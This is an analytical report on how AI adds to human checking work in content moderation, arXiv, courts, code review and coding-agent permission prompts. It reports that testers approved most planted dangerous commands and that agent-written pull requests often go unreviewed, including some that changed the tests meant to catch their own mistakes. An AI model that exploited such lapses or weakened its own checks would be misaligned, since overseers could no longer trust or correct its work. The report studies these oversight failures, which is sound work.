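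The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge a platform's moderation decisions. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million. If a person spent one minute on each appeal, the work would take 2.75 million hours, equivalent to roughly 800 people working full time for the two years.

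Maynard analysed platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and found that the platforms had overturned about 40% of appealed decisions, up from 30%. The increase may not mean much, because a few large services account for most of the appeals and platforms define complaints differently. Some of the overturned decisions were made by people, so these figures are better evidence of how much work disputes create than of how often AI is wrong. Some appeals are also baseless, and Maynard found that platforms suspend far more people for abusing appeals than for filing junk reports.

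Some users then take their case to an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) reports 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026, up from about 22,000 in the previous eleven months. The centre more than doubled its review team to keep up. Where it could review the content, it overturned the platform's decision about three quarters of the time. Users who go this far probably have stronger cases than most, but each case the centre reviews requires someone outside the platform to check the decision again.

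A platform can also keep its workload down by making complaints difficult. Reporting illegal content on Facebook or Instagram took 11 to 20 clicks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). On November 30, 2026, the European Commission gave Meta four months to reduce this to two clicks and to make its moderation decisions easier to challenge. Meta will probably receive more reports and appeals. Some will come from people who would previously have given up, so a larger workload would not mean that Meta's moderation had become less accurate.

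Automated screening can also create work for investigators. Roblox said in August 2025 that a new AI system for spotting early signs of child endangerment had helped it identify 1,200 reports of possible exploitation for the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Each report could protect a child, and someone outside the company has to assess it. We would need to know how many of the 1,200 reports contained enough information to act on to judge how well the system uses investigators' time.

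### Could people screen everything instead?

These problems don't mean that platforms should go back to having people look at everything. YouTube users post more than 20 million videos a day. Screening them at the Indian moderators' pace of 1,500 items per shift would take over 13,000 people every day, and that pace allows only 19 seconds per item, which is too short to watch most videos. At five minutes per video, it would take more than 200,000 people. These figures exclude comments, and YouTube removed two billion of those in one quarter of 2020. Roblox has estimated that screening its text and audio by hand would take "hundreds of thousands" of moderators working around the clock.

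Automation also spares moderators from seeing some of the disturbing material that can cause them lasting emotional harm. TikTok said its moderators removed 60% fewer shocking or graphic videos as its software took on more of them. Some tools show upsetting images in black and white, which researchers say is better for moderators' mental health.

Total hours of moderation may well have fallen at some companies. X, formerly Twitter, has halved its number of EU-based moderators since 2023, to 1,486, and a Meta contractor cut more than 2,000 jobs in Barcelona in April 2025. The remaining moderators can still have a harder job. TikTok says its moderators now concentrate on less common cases that depend heavily on context, which is what Bainbridge would have expected from automating the easy cases.

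### The cap on arXiv submissions

AI can also overload a screening queue by helping the people who submit to it. On arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before peer review, volunteer moderators check that each submission meets basic standards. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the site's monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026.

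The September 2026 submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets, about 22 for every 100 papers. Staff and moderators have to handle these as well as the papers.

Boboris explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, so moderators only had to restrict the few people who far exceeded it. Since October 1, arXiv has limited everyone to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and procedures.

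The case for a per-person limit is that a few people cause much of the work. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate part of the moderators' time. Other authors' papers can then wait for days or weeks. Moderators were also seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more cases of one study split into several papers.

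Submissions still rose in the cap's first month. In October arXiv received a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years. One month is too short to judge the policy, since submissions vary with the academic year and might have risen even more without it. The cap applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. It also has no effect on large numbers of people who each submit one or two weak papers.

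ArXiv had already tried other restrictions. In late 2025 it stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review elsewhere. According to The Decoder, the rule was meant to reduce moderators' work by relying more on outside reviewers. Those reviewers still have to read the papers, so the rule moves some of the checking to journals and conferences. In January 2026 arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work.

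Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap lets volunteer moderators' time determine how much science enters the record each month. Researchers who use AI well may now have more than two good papers to share in a month, and even rejected submissions count towards their limit. The cap does delay a productive researcher's third good paper as well as a third bad one. However, moderators' time was already limiting how quickly papers appeared, and without the cap a researcher with one good paper has to wait behind everyone who submitted ten.

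## Courts: AI tools for judges and AI-written filings

AI affects a court's workload in two ways. Judges and their staff use it to summarise documents and draft rulings, which can save time but gives them something new to check. People who bring cases use it to write complaints and motions, which makes suing cheaper and gives courts more to read. A court generally has to deal with every case people bring, whereas arXiv could limit each person to two papers a month. The evidence of extra work is much stronger for these filings than for the judges' own tools.

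### What a judge has to check

A draft ruling can go wrong in several ways, and some faults take far longer to find than others.

| Possible fault | How to check for it | What the time depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A cited case doesn't exist or doesn't support the point | Look it up and read the passage | Number of citations |
| A reference to the evidence is wrong | Open the page and compare | Number of references |
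| A fact or argument is missing | Read the evidence and the parties' briefs | Length of the whole record |
| The reasoning is faulty | Work through the legal argument | Difficulty of the case |

A checker can find an invented citation fairly quickly by looking up each citation in the draft. At three minutes each, checking 20 citations takes an hour. An omission gives the checker nothing to look up, so they must already know the record or read it.

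*Judging AI* (2025), an article by a US federal judge, gives an example from a challenge to a Texas election law that the judge presided over. The case had about 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of trial transcript. Experienced legal staff typically summarise about 25 pages of testimony an hour. Even at twice that pace, a clerk would need 100 hours to check an AI summary against the transcript for omissions.

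The judge asked Merlin's software to summarise how Texans can vote from their cars, and asked an intern to summarise one witness's account. The software answered in seconds, with links to testimony from several witnesses. But only the intern's summary included the facts that the process can take 45 minutes or more and that the law at issue in the trial requires a private helper to sign an oath. A clerk could check every link in the software's summary, find no errors and still not learn either fact.

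After publishing a ruling on the same issue, the judge also had the software draft one for comparison. Only two or three of its 12 pages were relevant. The rest covered other parts of the law and even parties no longer in the case. The draft applied the legal test the judge had chosen, but the judge suspected it did so only because the side arguing for that test had filed more briefs. The judge then had to write a much longer prompt that already contained some of the legal analysis. The software used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and today's models would probably do much better. The experiment is therefore a better guide to what judges must check than to how often they will find a fault.

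Summaries may save little time for the same reason. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. When AI highlighted the important passages, the students took 30% less time with no measurable loss of quality, but AI summaries alone saved no time. A reader with a highlighted document still has the whole text and can notice what the AI missed.

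In most cases the parties do some of this checking, because the losing side has good reason to point out what the judge overlooked, but this safeguard is missing when one side never appears.

### The California pilots

Two of California's largest courts are testing a tool from the company Learned Hand, which uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Los Angeles began its pilot in February 2026 under a contract worth about $314,000, according to *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, a CalMatters report published by LAist. Six civil judges and their research attorneys use the tool to research the law, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. The pilot runs into early 2027, and judges must review and edit every AI draft before it becomes a tentative ruling, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings*.

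Riverside's pilot is smaller. Seven attorneys who work on civil and probate cases have access under a $10,000 agreement. They mainly use the tool to draft research memos for judges, not tentative rulings.

Neither court has announced that it is measuring how long the checking takes. Los Angeles evaluates the tool every quarter against what it expects of a law clerk, such as accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing. A tool could meet these expectations and still take more time to check than it saves. Riverside's chief executive said the main question was whether the tool helps staff, but the court had set no thresholds for expanding its use.

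Even timing the reviews might not show how long checking would take in daily use. The Los Angeles court told CalMatters that it was testing the tool on motions that judges had already decided, although the contract also allows live cases. People who already know a case can spot an omission much faster than those reading it for the first time, so the test would understate the checking time.

Learned Hand says that its Deep Verify feature checks every sentence of a draft against the sources it cites. If it works well, it could save judges much of the time they would spend checking citations, but checking each sentence would not reveal what the draft leaves out. The company says it tests the tool for accuracy and bias, but it had not published any results when CalMatters reported on the pilots.

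Some lawyers and judges also worry that a draft will influence a judge who has not yet formed a view. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles County district attorney, said the same can happen with a draft by a human clerk. A judge could guard against this by deciding the motion before opening the draft, but the draft would then save only writing time.

### Alaska and England

Setting up an AI tool can take a court a lot of work. The Alaska court system built a chatbot to answer the public's questions about probate, the legal process of settling a dead person's estate. Perlo (2026), in *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly*, describes a yearlong project with repeated delays. The chatbot sometimes made things up. According to a copy of that report in the AI Incident Database, it told people looking for legal help to try the alumni network of Alaska's law school, but Alaska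 has no law school.

Staff tested the chatbot by asking it questions, recording each answer and rating its accuracy and clarity. They cut the list from 91 questions to 15, according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast about court management. The shorter list makes each round of testing less work but leaves more kinds of question untested.

The Alaska Court System offers a chatbot on its website. Thomson Reuters' *Chatbots for justice* describes a team of five or six people, including two or three staff attorneys, and says a first chatbot project often takes about 30% of each member's time. That equals one and a half to two full-time staff. Thomson Reuters sells legal software, and the 30% figure is a rule of thumb rather than a record of hours. It also excludes any time the chatbot saves staff who would otherwise answer the same questions.

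The Ministry of Justice plans to give Crown Court judges in England AI assistants that analyse case material, research the law and identify cases ready for trial, according to Scottish Legal News' *Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*. The test has not yet produced results.

### Default judgments in Los Angeles

Worledge and colleagues measured checking time in an experiment outside the courtroom. When the defendant in a debt case doesn't respond to the lawsuit, the creditor can ask the court for a *default judgment*, which grants the claim without a trial. Only 6% of defendants in Los Angeles debt cases respond. The court's attorneys review as many as 30,000 requests a year and spend about four minutes on each, although each must meet more than a dozen legal requirements.

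The researchers examined 188 cases in which the court had granted the request. The court should have refused the request in 4% of them, awarded less money in 10%, and required the creditor to correct the paperwork first in 32%. These faults would have been easy to miss in four minutes, since the average file is about 55 pages long.

They then built an assistant that recommends whether a case meets each requirement and quotes the evidence. To test it, they had 66 law students review 12 cases each and randomly chose which students had the assistant. Students with the assistant took 25.9% less time per requirement, saving about 90 seconds per case, and averaged about 94% accuracy, compared with 88% for those without it.

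The assistant saved the most time on requirements where students had to search many pages for one fact, such as the date of the last payment. Such a fact takes a long time to find but only seconds to confirm, so checking it easily meets the break-even condition for drafts. The saving was smaller and statistically uncertain when students had to trace a debt through several owners, which takes more reasoning.

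The assistant can support a recommendation of "satisfied" with a quotation. A recommendation of "not satisfied" can be harder to check because it may mean that the assistant found no adequate evidence anywhere in the file, which no quotation can prove. Students caught most of the wrong recommendations but accepted some.

The students had little experience and up to ten minutes per case, so court attorneys may save less time. If the attorneys also became 25.9% faster, they would save about a minute per case, or roughly 500 hours a year across 30,000 requests.

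### The trial in Pakistan

The strongest evidence from working courts also suggests that AI can save judges time. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a trial with 1,559 judges, about half of Pakistan's trial judges. The researchers built an assistant called JudgeGPT on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches about 128,000 court opinions and 943 statutes to answer each question, and it includes footnotes that the judge can open.

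The researchers randomly assigned the judges to three groups:

| Group | Judges | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and training in how to use it | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| The general course only | 182 | none (baseline) | none (baseline) |

The targeted training was six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with practical assignments. Judges practised researching, summarising and drafting, and learned to check the tool's answers against the sources. As the table shows, judges who took this training used JudgeGPT far more than those who took only the general course.

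Pakistan's court records count resolved cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of judges they had assigned to JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024. They estimated that the assignment led a district with the median share, about 20%, to resolve 1,848 more cases a year, which is 6.3% of the average district's total.

Judges with JudgeGPT did not report working more. Before the trial, judges spent about 16 hours a week on legal research and writing and 11 on administration. Neither figure changed noticeably with the tool, nor did their ratings of workload and work-life balance. These are judges' own estimates, and the researchers did not measure checking time separately, so judges may have spent more time checking and less time writing.

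The extra speed did not lead to more appeals. The number per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%. That figure covers only appeals within the district courts, and it may take years to find out whether higher courts overturn more of the decisions.

To assess quality, the researchers had a GPT model compare opinions each judge wrote before and after the trial began. It rated the later opinion better about 59% of the time for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and 42% of the time for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who compared a sample agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other. The opinions became no harder to read. This is encouraging, but the judges themselves submitted the opinions, and a GPT model may rate writing more highly when another GPT model helped produce it.

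The 6.3% increase looks too large to come from the tool alone. If it came entirely from the 20% of judges with JudgeGPT, each of them would have resolved about 32% more cases. The average judge decides 115 cases a month, so that is around 440 extra cases a year. But judges in the targeted group entered only about 212 prompts each, so each prompt would have to account for about two extra cases. Judges may have reused what they learned in later cases or shared it with colleagues, but that probably explains only part of the gap.

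Differences between districts may explain some of the rest. The share of judges with JudgeGPT depended partly on how many had volunteered, and districts with more volunteers may have been improving for other reasons, although the researchers found little sign of this in earlier years. The general-course groups began training in February 2025, after the case counts end, so the estimate can't separate the tool's effect from the training's. The trial is good evidence that JudgeGPT did not slow the courts down, but how much it sped them up is less certain.

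The training probably helped because it steered judges towards work that is quick to check. Trained judges used JudgeGPT more for improving text and summarising, and less for open-ended legal questions, where it was more likely to invent an answer. A judge can quickly check a clearer version of their own paragraph because they already know what it should say. However, nearly 60% of all prompts still asked JudgeGPT to explain the law or a legal concept, so this shift only partly accounts for the benefit of training.

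Pakistan's judges also had a lot to gain from AI tools. The country has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its trial judges have little help with research or drafting. The same judges saved time on writing and checked the output, whereas on a software team the author saves time and a colleague has more to read.

The claim that AI adds to courts' work is based on counts of filings and judges' comments on them. No court pilot has reported a net rise in checking time.

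### Filings by people without lawyers

For about two decades, people without lawyers accounted for roughly 11% of US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the share rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The growth came mostly in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is setting out the facts in the right form. There was essentially no growth in patent and securities cases, which demand more expertise.

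The cases also became busier. A court's *docket* lists every motion, response, order and hearing in a case. By the second quarter of 2025, the average court had 158% more docket entries from the first 180 days of self-represented cases than before AI tools became common. The cases did not end sooner. These counts don't measure hours of work, since a one-line notice counts as much as a 40-page motion. Lawyers may also be adding to the work, since cases with lawyers had 23% more entries each, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare*.

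A court's workload can grow a good deal even if the number of cases barely changes. *The New Pro Se* (2026) reports that after AI tools became widely available, the average number of cases filed per quarter rose by only 2.9%, from 36,697 to 37,765. Cases filed by plaintiffs without a lawyer rose by 54.7%, from 4,152 to 6,423, or about 24 more per quarter for each of the 94 federal district courts. These cases tend to take more of a judge's attention, because judges must read the plaintiffs' filings generously and often have to explain the procedure.

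It is harder to tell how much of this AI caused. Everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time, so Shah and Levy call their results descriptive. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, tried to isolate the effect by comparing prisoners' cases with everyone else's, presumably because few prisoners can use a chatbot. Self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more among non-prisoners than among prisoners, or 5.7 points after adjusting for an earlier trend. All three work for micro1, a company that produces tests of legal AI.

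Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that economic hardship could explain much of the rise, because people who fall behind on their debts get sued and cannot afford a lawyer. It also notes that federal agencies cut back consumer and civil rights enforcement in 2025, which left more people to sue for themselves. Comparing the public with prisoners does not rule out these explanations, because neither change affects prisoners in the same way.

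Georgetown Law also doubts the paper's most direct evidence of AI use. Shah and Levy ran detection software on 1,600 complaints and found that the share containing AI-written text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Georgetown Law objects that such software often flags human writing and that the accuracy test the paper cites did not cover legal text. But the software flagged only one of the 800 complaints in the sample from before 2023, so false alarms can't explain much of the rise. The software may also miss AI text that people have edited, so the true share could be higher.

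Local causes also contribute to the rise in self-represented filings. In Vermont, these filings rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in fiscal 2024, almost all of them petitions against the US immigration service. AI probably explains a substantial part of the national rise, but nobody has reliably measured how much.

Georgetown Law's strongest objection is to calling these filings a burden. It notes that, in Shah and Levy's own data, people without lawyers now lose slightly less often and settle slightly more often. If AI helps people with good claims reach a court, the extra work is part of the courts' job. Judges still have to find time for it, and US federal courts cannot get more judges unless Congress creates the posts.

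### Invented citations

AI has made some filings easier to deal with. Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, said that people without lawyers now submit better complaints and better-informed responses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*. She also described a brief that at first "seemed to make a lot of sense" but turned out to cite cases that did not exist. Because a brief with invented cases can now be fluent, judges can no longer rely on bad writing as a sign to be careful and have to look up the citations.

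The researcher Damien Charlotin has documented hundreds of AI errors by litigants, lawyers and judges. LAist reports that nearly 90 of the cases were in courts in California in less than two years, or about four or five a month statewide. The list includes only errors that somebody noticed, so the true number is higher.

Clerks who check filings for invented cases spend most of that time on filings that contain none. If one brief in 50 cites an invented case and checking each brief's citations takes half an hour, a clerk spends 25 hours for every brief that cites one. Software can look up whether a case exists in a database, but a person may still have to judge whether a real case supports the argument.

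Courts also spend time dealing with the errors they find. A judge has to consider the facts before imposing a penalty such as the $10,000 fine a Los Angeles lawyer had to pay for citing cases that don't exist. Judges have made similar mistakes, and the US Senate investigated federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey over AI-drafted decisions with serious factual errors.

Worledge and colleagues warn that companies that buy old debts may also use AI to file more cases. The number of collection cases in Los Angeles is already rising. At four minutes each, 30,000 default requests take the court's attorneys 2,000 hours a year. If the assistant cut the time per request by 25.9%, the total would fall to about 1,480 hours, but a 35% rise in requests would bring it back to 2,000.

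## What happens when reviewers cannot keep up

A court with enough attorney hours for a year's requests can still fall behind, because requests don't arrive evenly. A busy week leaves a backlog, which the attorneys can clear only if they have spare time in later weeks. Extra work from AI uses up that spare time first, so delays can grow long even when the total workload is still within what the attorneys can handle.

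### Why delay grows faster than volume

Queueing theory has a formula for the simplest case, in which one reviewer takes items in the order they arrive. As long as fewer items arrive each day than the reviewer can complete, on average:

**time from arrival to completion = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)**

For a reviewer who can complete 10 items a day, this gives:

| Arrivals per day | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to completion | Average number of unfinished items |
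|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | half a day | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 10 | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Going from 8 arrivals a day to 9.5 means 19% more work but four times the delay. A reviewer who is busy 80% of the time can catch up fairly soon after a bad day, but one who is busy 95% of the time has so little slack that the next bad day often comes before the backlog is cleared. The last column follows from Little's law, under which the average number of items in a queue equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each item spends there.

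The formula assumes that items arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that most reviews are short but a few are very long. It also assumes that nobody withdraws an item and that the reviewer works at the same pace however long the queue gets. If items arrived at regular intervals and each took the same time to review, no queue would form until arrivals passed 10 a day. If items arrive in batches, as when curl's maintainers received 45 vulnerability reports in one email, delays are worse than the formula predicts. Delays are usually shorter when several reviewers share one queue than when each has their own. The exact figures therefore won't fit most workplaces, but delay rises steeply near full capacity in any queue with uneven arrivals.

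When items keep arriving faster than reviewers can check them, the backlog grows by the difference. If 12 items arrive each working day and reviewers can check 10, the backlog reaches 200 items after 100 working days. Clearing it would take 20 working days even if nothing else arrived.

Hiring more reviewers only delays overload if the work keeps growing by a fixed percentage each year. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) calculates that when the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the review staff postpones overload by 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the load by 95% postpones it by 11.4 years. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left, so Naito favours limits on how much people can submit, such as arXiv's cap. The calculation assumes that growth continues at the same rate, which it may not. Growth can also be much faster for a while. Naito cites the Japan Patent Office,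 which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting.

### Less checking instead of more hours

Reviewers rarely let a queue grow indefinitely. They can instead check fewer items or check each one less carefully. The verification burden may not rise then, because it includes only the hours people spend checking.

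Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, an economics paper, gives a formula for the share of work that gets checked when people cannot cover all of it. Let *m* be the share of the checking that a machine can do:

**checked share = m + (1 − m) × (human time available / human time needed)**

If a machine can check 20% of documents and people have time to check half of the rest, 60% get checked (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). If the volume then doubles and the staff stays the same, people can check only a quarter of the rest, and the total falls to 40% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25). If the volume grows from 100 documents to 200, the number left unchecked therefore triples, from 40 to 120. If a machine can check every document, the total stays at 100% however much the volume grows.

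The formula leaves out how many of the unchecked documents contain errors and whether people choose the riskiest ones to check. It also counts each document as either checked or unchecked, while many reviewers would rather give every document a little less attention than skip some. Gan found signs of this at ICLR, a large AI research conference. Each paper has still received about four reviews since 2021 despite the growth in submissions, but reviews have become shorter since 2022 and reviewers have reported less confidence in them. Shorter reviews are not necessarily worse, and the conference may also have had to recruit less experienced reviewers.

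Patent offices provide more direct evidence that less time leads to worse checking. Patent examiners get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. Research cited by Naito found that after being promoted, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and that the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

More accurate AI does not necessarily solve this problem, because the number of harmful mistakes depends on volume as well as accuracy. In Naito's example, AI helps developers send a review agency three times as many applications, and the agency improves its screening enough to halve its error rate. It still approves 1.5 times as many harmful products as before. An agency that used to approve 20 harmful products out of 1,000 applications would approve 30 out of 3,000. To keep the number at 20, it would have to cut its error rate by two thirds.

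Naito concludes that the system has become more dangerous. There are more harmful approvals in total, but each application is now less likely to end in one, and the extra applications may include many useful products. Ten more harmful approvals could be worth accepting for hundreds more good ones if the extra products are new medicines. If they are mostly near-copies of existing products, the public gets little in return for the extra harm.

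### Permission requests and rare errors

Naito cites research showing that inspectors miss a disproportionate share of problems when problems are rare. One likely reason is that after hundreds of sound items, inspectors naturally spend less time looking at each one. Another is that an inspector who hardly ever sees a fault may need stronger evidence to believe that something odd is one. Attention also fades within half an hour, as Bainbridge points out, which makes misses even more likely.

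Coding agents put their users in this position. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command on the user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are safe, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them, and the high rate does not prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude proposes, so they evidently read some of what it asks them to approve.

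Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous request by having a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, so most were recognisable as dangerous.

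The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, and people may take more care on real projects. Testers who clicked through quickly may also have reached 50 requests sooner, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to replace most permission requests with the classifier. Even so, 13.6% is so low that real users would have to be several times more careful than the testers for these requests to be a reliable safeguard.

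Many users have stopped answering permission requests. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with these requests switched off, and that 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the software not to ask again about a type of command. The Decoder reports that in an earlier study of Claude Code, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users gave it more freedom. Experienced users may have good reasons, such as knowing which tasks the agent handles well.

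Fewer errors can get through even when reviewers become less vigilant, provided the AI system makes fewer errors to begin with. Suppose a system's error rate drops from 10% to 1%, and its reviewers, seeing fewer errors, go from catching 90% of them to catching 50%. Missed errors per 1,000 items fall from 10 to 5. After a tenfold drop in errors, more can get through than before only if the reviewers used to catch over 90%. If they went from catching 95% to catching 40%, for instance, missed errors would rise from 5 to 6. The greater danger is that an organisation keeps assuming its reviewers catch 90% of errors and uses the system for more serious work on that basis.

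### Automation bias and fatigue

*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, a theoretical paper on who should pay when AI advice causes harm, treats it as a user's overestimate of the algorithm's accuracy, according to its summary. A person with this bias may accept a wrong answer even when fully alert. Fatigue is a separate problem, since a tired person may miss an error despite knowing that the system makes mistakes.

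Alert fatigue usually starts with signals that are mostly wrong, so people learn to ignore them, whereas automation bias is more likely when the output is mostly right. Employers can reduce fatigue with breaks and shorter queues, but a rested reviewer who overestimates the system will still check too little. Reviewers with this bias need a better idea of where the system fails, which is hard to give them. Naito cites a review in which having the AI explain itself often failed to reduce automation bias.

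Both may have played a part in Anthropic's experiment. Fatigue can hardly explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session. They may have trusted Claude too much, not understood the commands or not cared what happened in a practice environment. The later decline could come from fatigue, but also from growing trust, since each tester had seen dozens of harmless requests by then.

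Some evidence suggests that a similar change happens over months of code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests written by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they put 22% less effort into comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The wait for a finished review rose 3.5-fold, which the paper attributes to longer queues rather than closer inspection.

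The paper interprets this as habituation, meaning approval had become a reflex. But the reviewers may also have learned which agent-written changes they could safely approve. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up, again found that approval rises with experience, even after allowing for the date and the size of the change. It did not find the low-effort wording in reviewers' comments that its rubber-stamping hypothesis predicted. Researchers would need to count the faults in the changes reviewers approved to tell habituation from learning.

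### The price of vigilance

A reviewer can also deliberately skip checks. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that the pay needed to prevent this rises as AI becomes more reliable. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* calls the result the "human-AI contracting paradox".

Suppose that checking an item costs a worker effort worth $1 and would reveal any error. The employer cannot see whether the worker has checked, so it pays a bonus for every item that turns out to be correct. A worker who skips the check loses the bonus only when the AI is wrong. Checking is therefore worthwhile for the worker only if:

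**bonus ≥ cost of checking / AI's error rate**

The bonus has to be at least $10 per item with an error rate of 10%, and $100 with an error rate of 1%. The employer also pays it for every item the AI got right by itself.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) state the assumptions and prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. The employer cannot observe effort and bases pay only on whether the results are correct. Workers know the payment rule and the AI's error rate, and choose the effort that leaves them best off. If pay is proportional to the number of correct results and workers are indifferent to risk, the cost of sustaining a given effort grows at least in proportion to one divided by the error rate. Cleverer payment rules might slow the increase a great deal, but the cost still rises without limit as errors become rarer.

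These assumptions fit a data labeller paid by the piece better than they fit a doctor. A doctor may check a draft out of concern for the patient or fear of losing their licence, and a hospital can see from its logs whether the doctor opened the record. Wharton says professional norms alone are not enough to sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but the model does not test this. Workers may also misjudge the AI's error rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how such misjudgements affect effort. A worker who overestimates the AI will presumably check even less than Bastani and Cachon's argument implies.

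Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. If the employer secretly puts a known error into 5% of items and pays $20 for each one a worker corrects, checking an item earns the worker an average of 0.05 × $20 = $1, however rare the AI's own errors are. The employer's cost no longer rises as the AI improves. The planted errors have to resemble real ones closely enough that workers can't tell them apart. Workers also spend part of their time correcting planted errors.

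An employer could also accept occasional failures, delay adopting the AI or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Choosing worse AI seems wasteful if planted errors can keep people alert instead. Wharton also suggests using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look. But reviewers' time is still limited, even with higher pay and better-targeted checks. As Naito points out, even a motivated reviewer can check only so much.

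### Code merged without human review

Public records on GitHub, a site where developers share code, show how much AI-written code people merge without a recorded review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in fairly popular projects and found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. Many of these projects may review little of anyone's code, however. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, the difference almost disappeared:

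| In projects with both kinds | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 30.1% | 30.8% |

People were therefore about as likely to review an agent's work as a colleague's. But about 26% of their comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Some of the human review in the table was therefore people directing the agent.

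*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) looked only at merged pull requests. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written ones had no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. If reviewers were simply giving up, one would expect the share to rise. By contrast, human review became less common at the mid-sized company that told its engineers to double their output, a kind of target most open-source projects do not have.

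The figures also depend on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues report that for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it; the equivalent figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if they count as the author. Counting them as the author seems fairer, since a second reviewer is meant to be someone who did not choose the approach.

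Missing reviews matter most for changes that can do a lot of damage. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) covers agent-written pull requests from June and July 2025 that changed both a program and the files controlling how the project tests and releases it. Such a change can weaken the tests meant to catch its own mistakes. In two datasets, 43.1% and 56.2% of these pull requests had no outside review, and people typically merged them in under 31 minutes.

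Among contributors without permission to merge code themselves, the odds of a human review were 63.7% lower when the author was an agent. For example, if people reviewed 70% of such changes from human authors, they would review about 46% of those from agents. These changes made up only about 4.5% of agent-written pull requests. The data also come from the period when, by Agarwal and colleagues' count, unreviewed merges were most common, so projects may well be more careful now.

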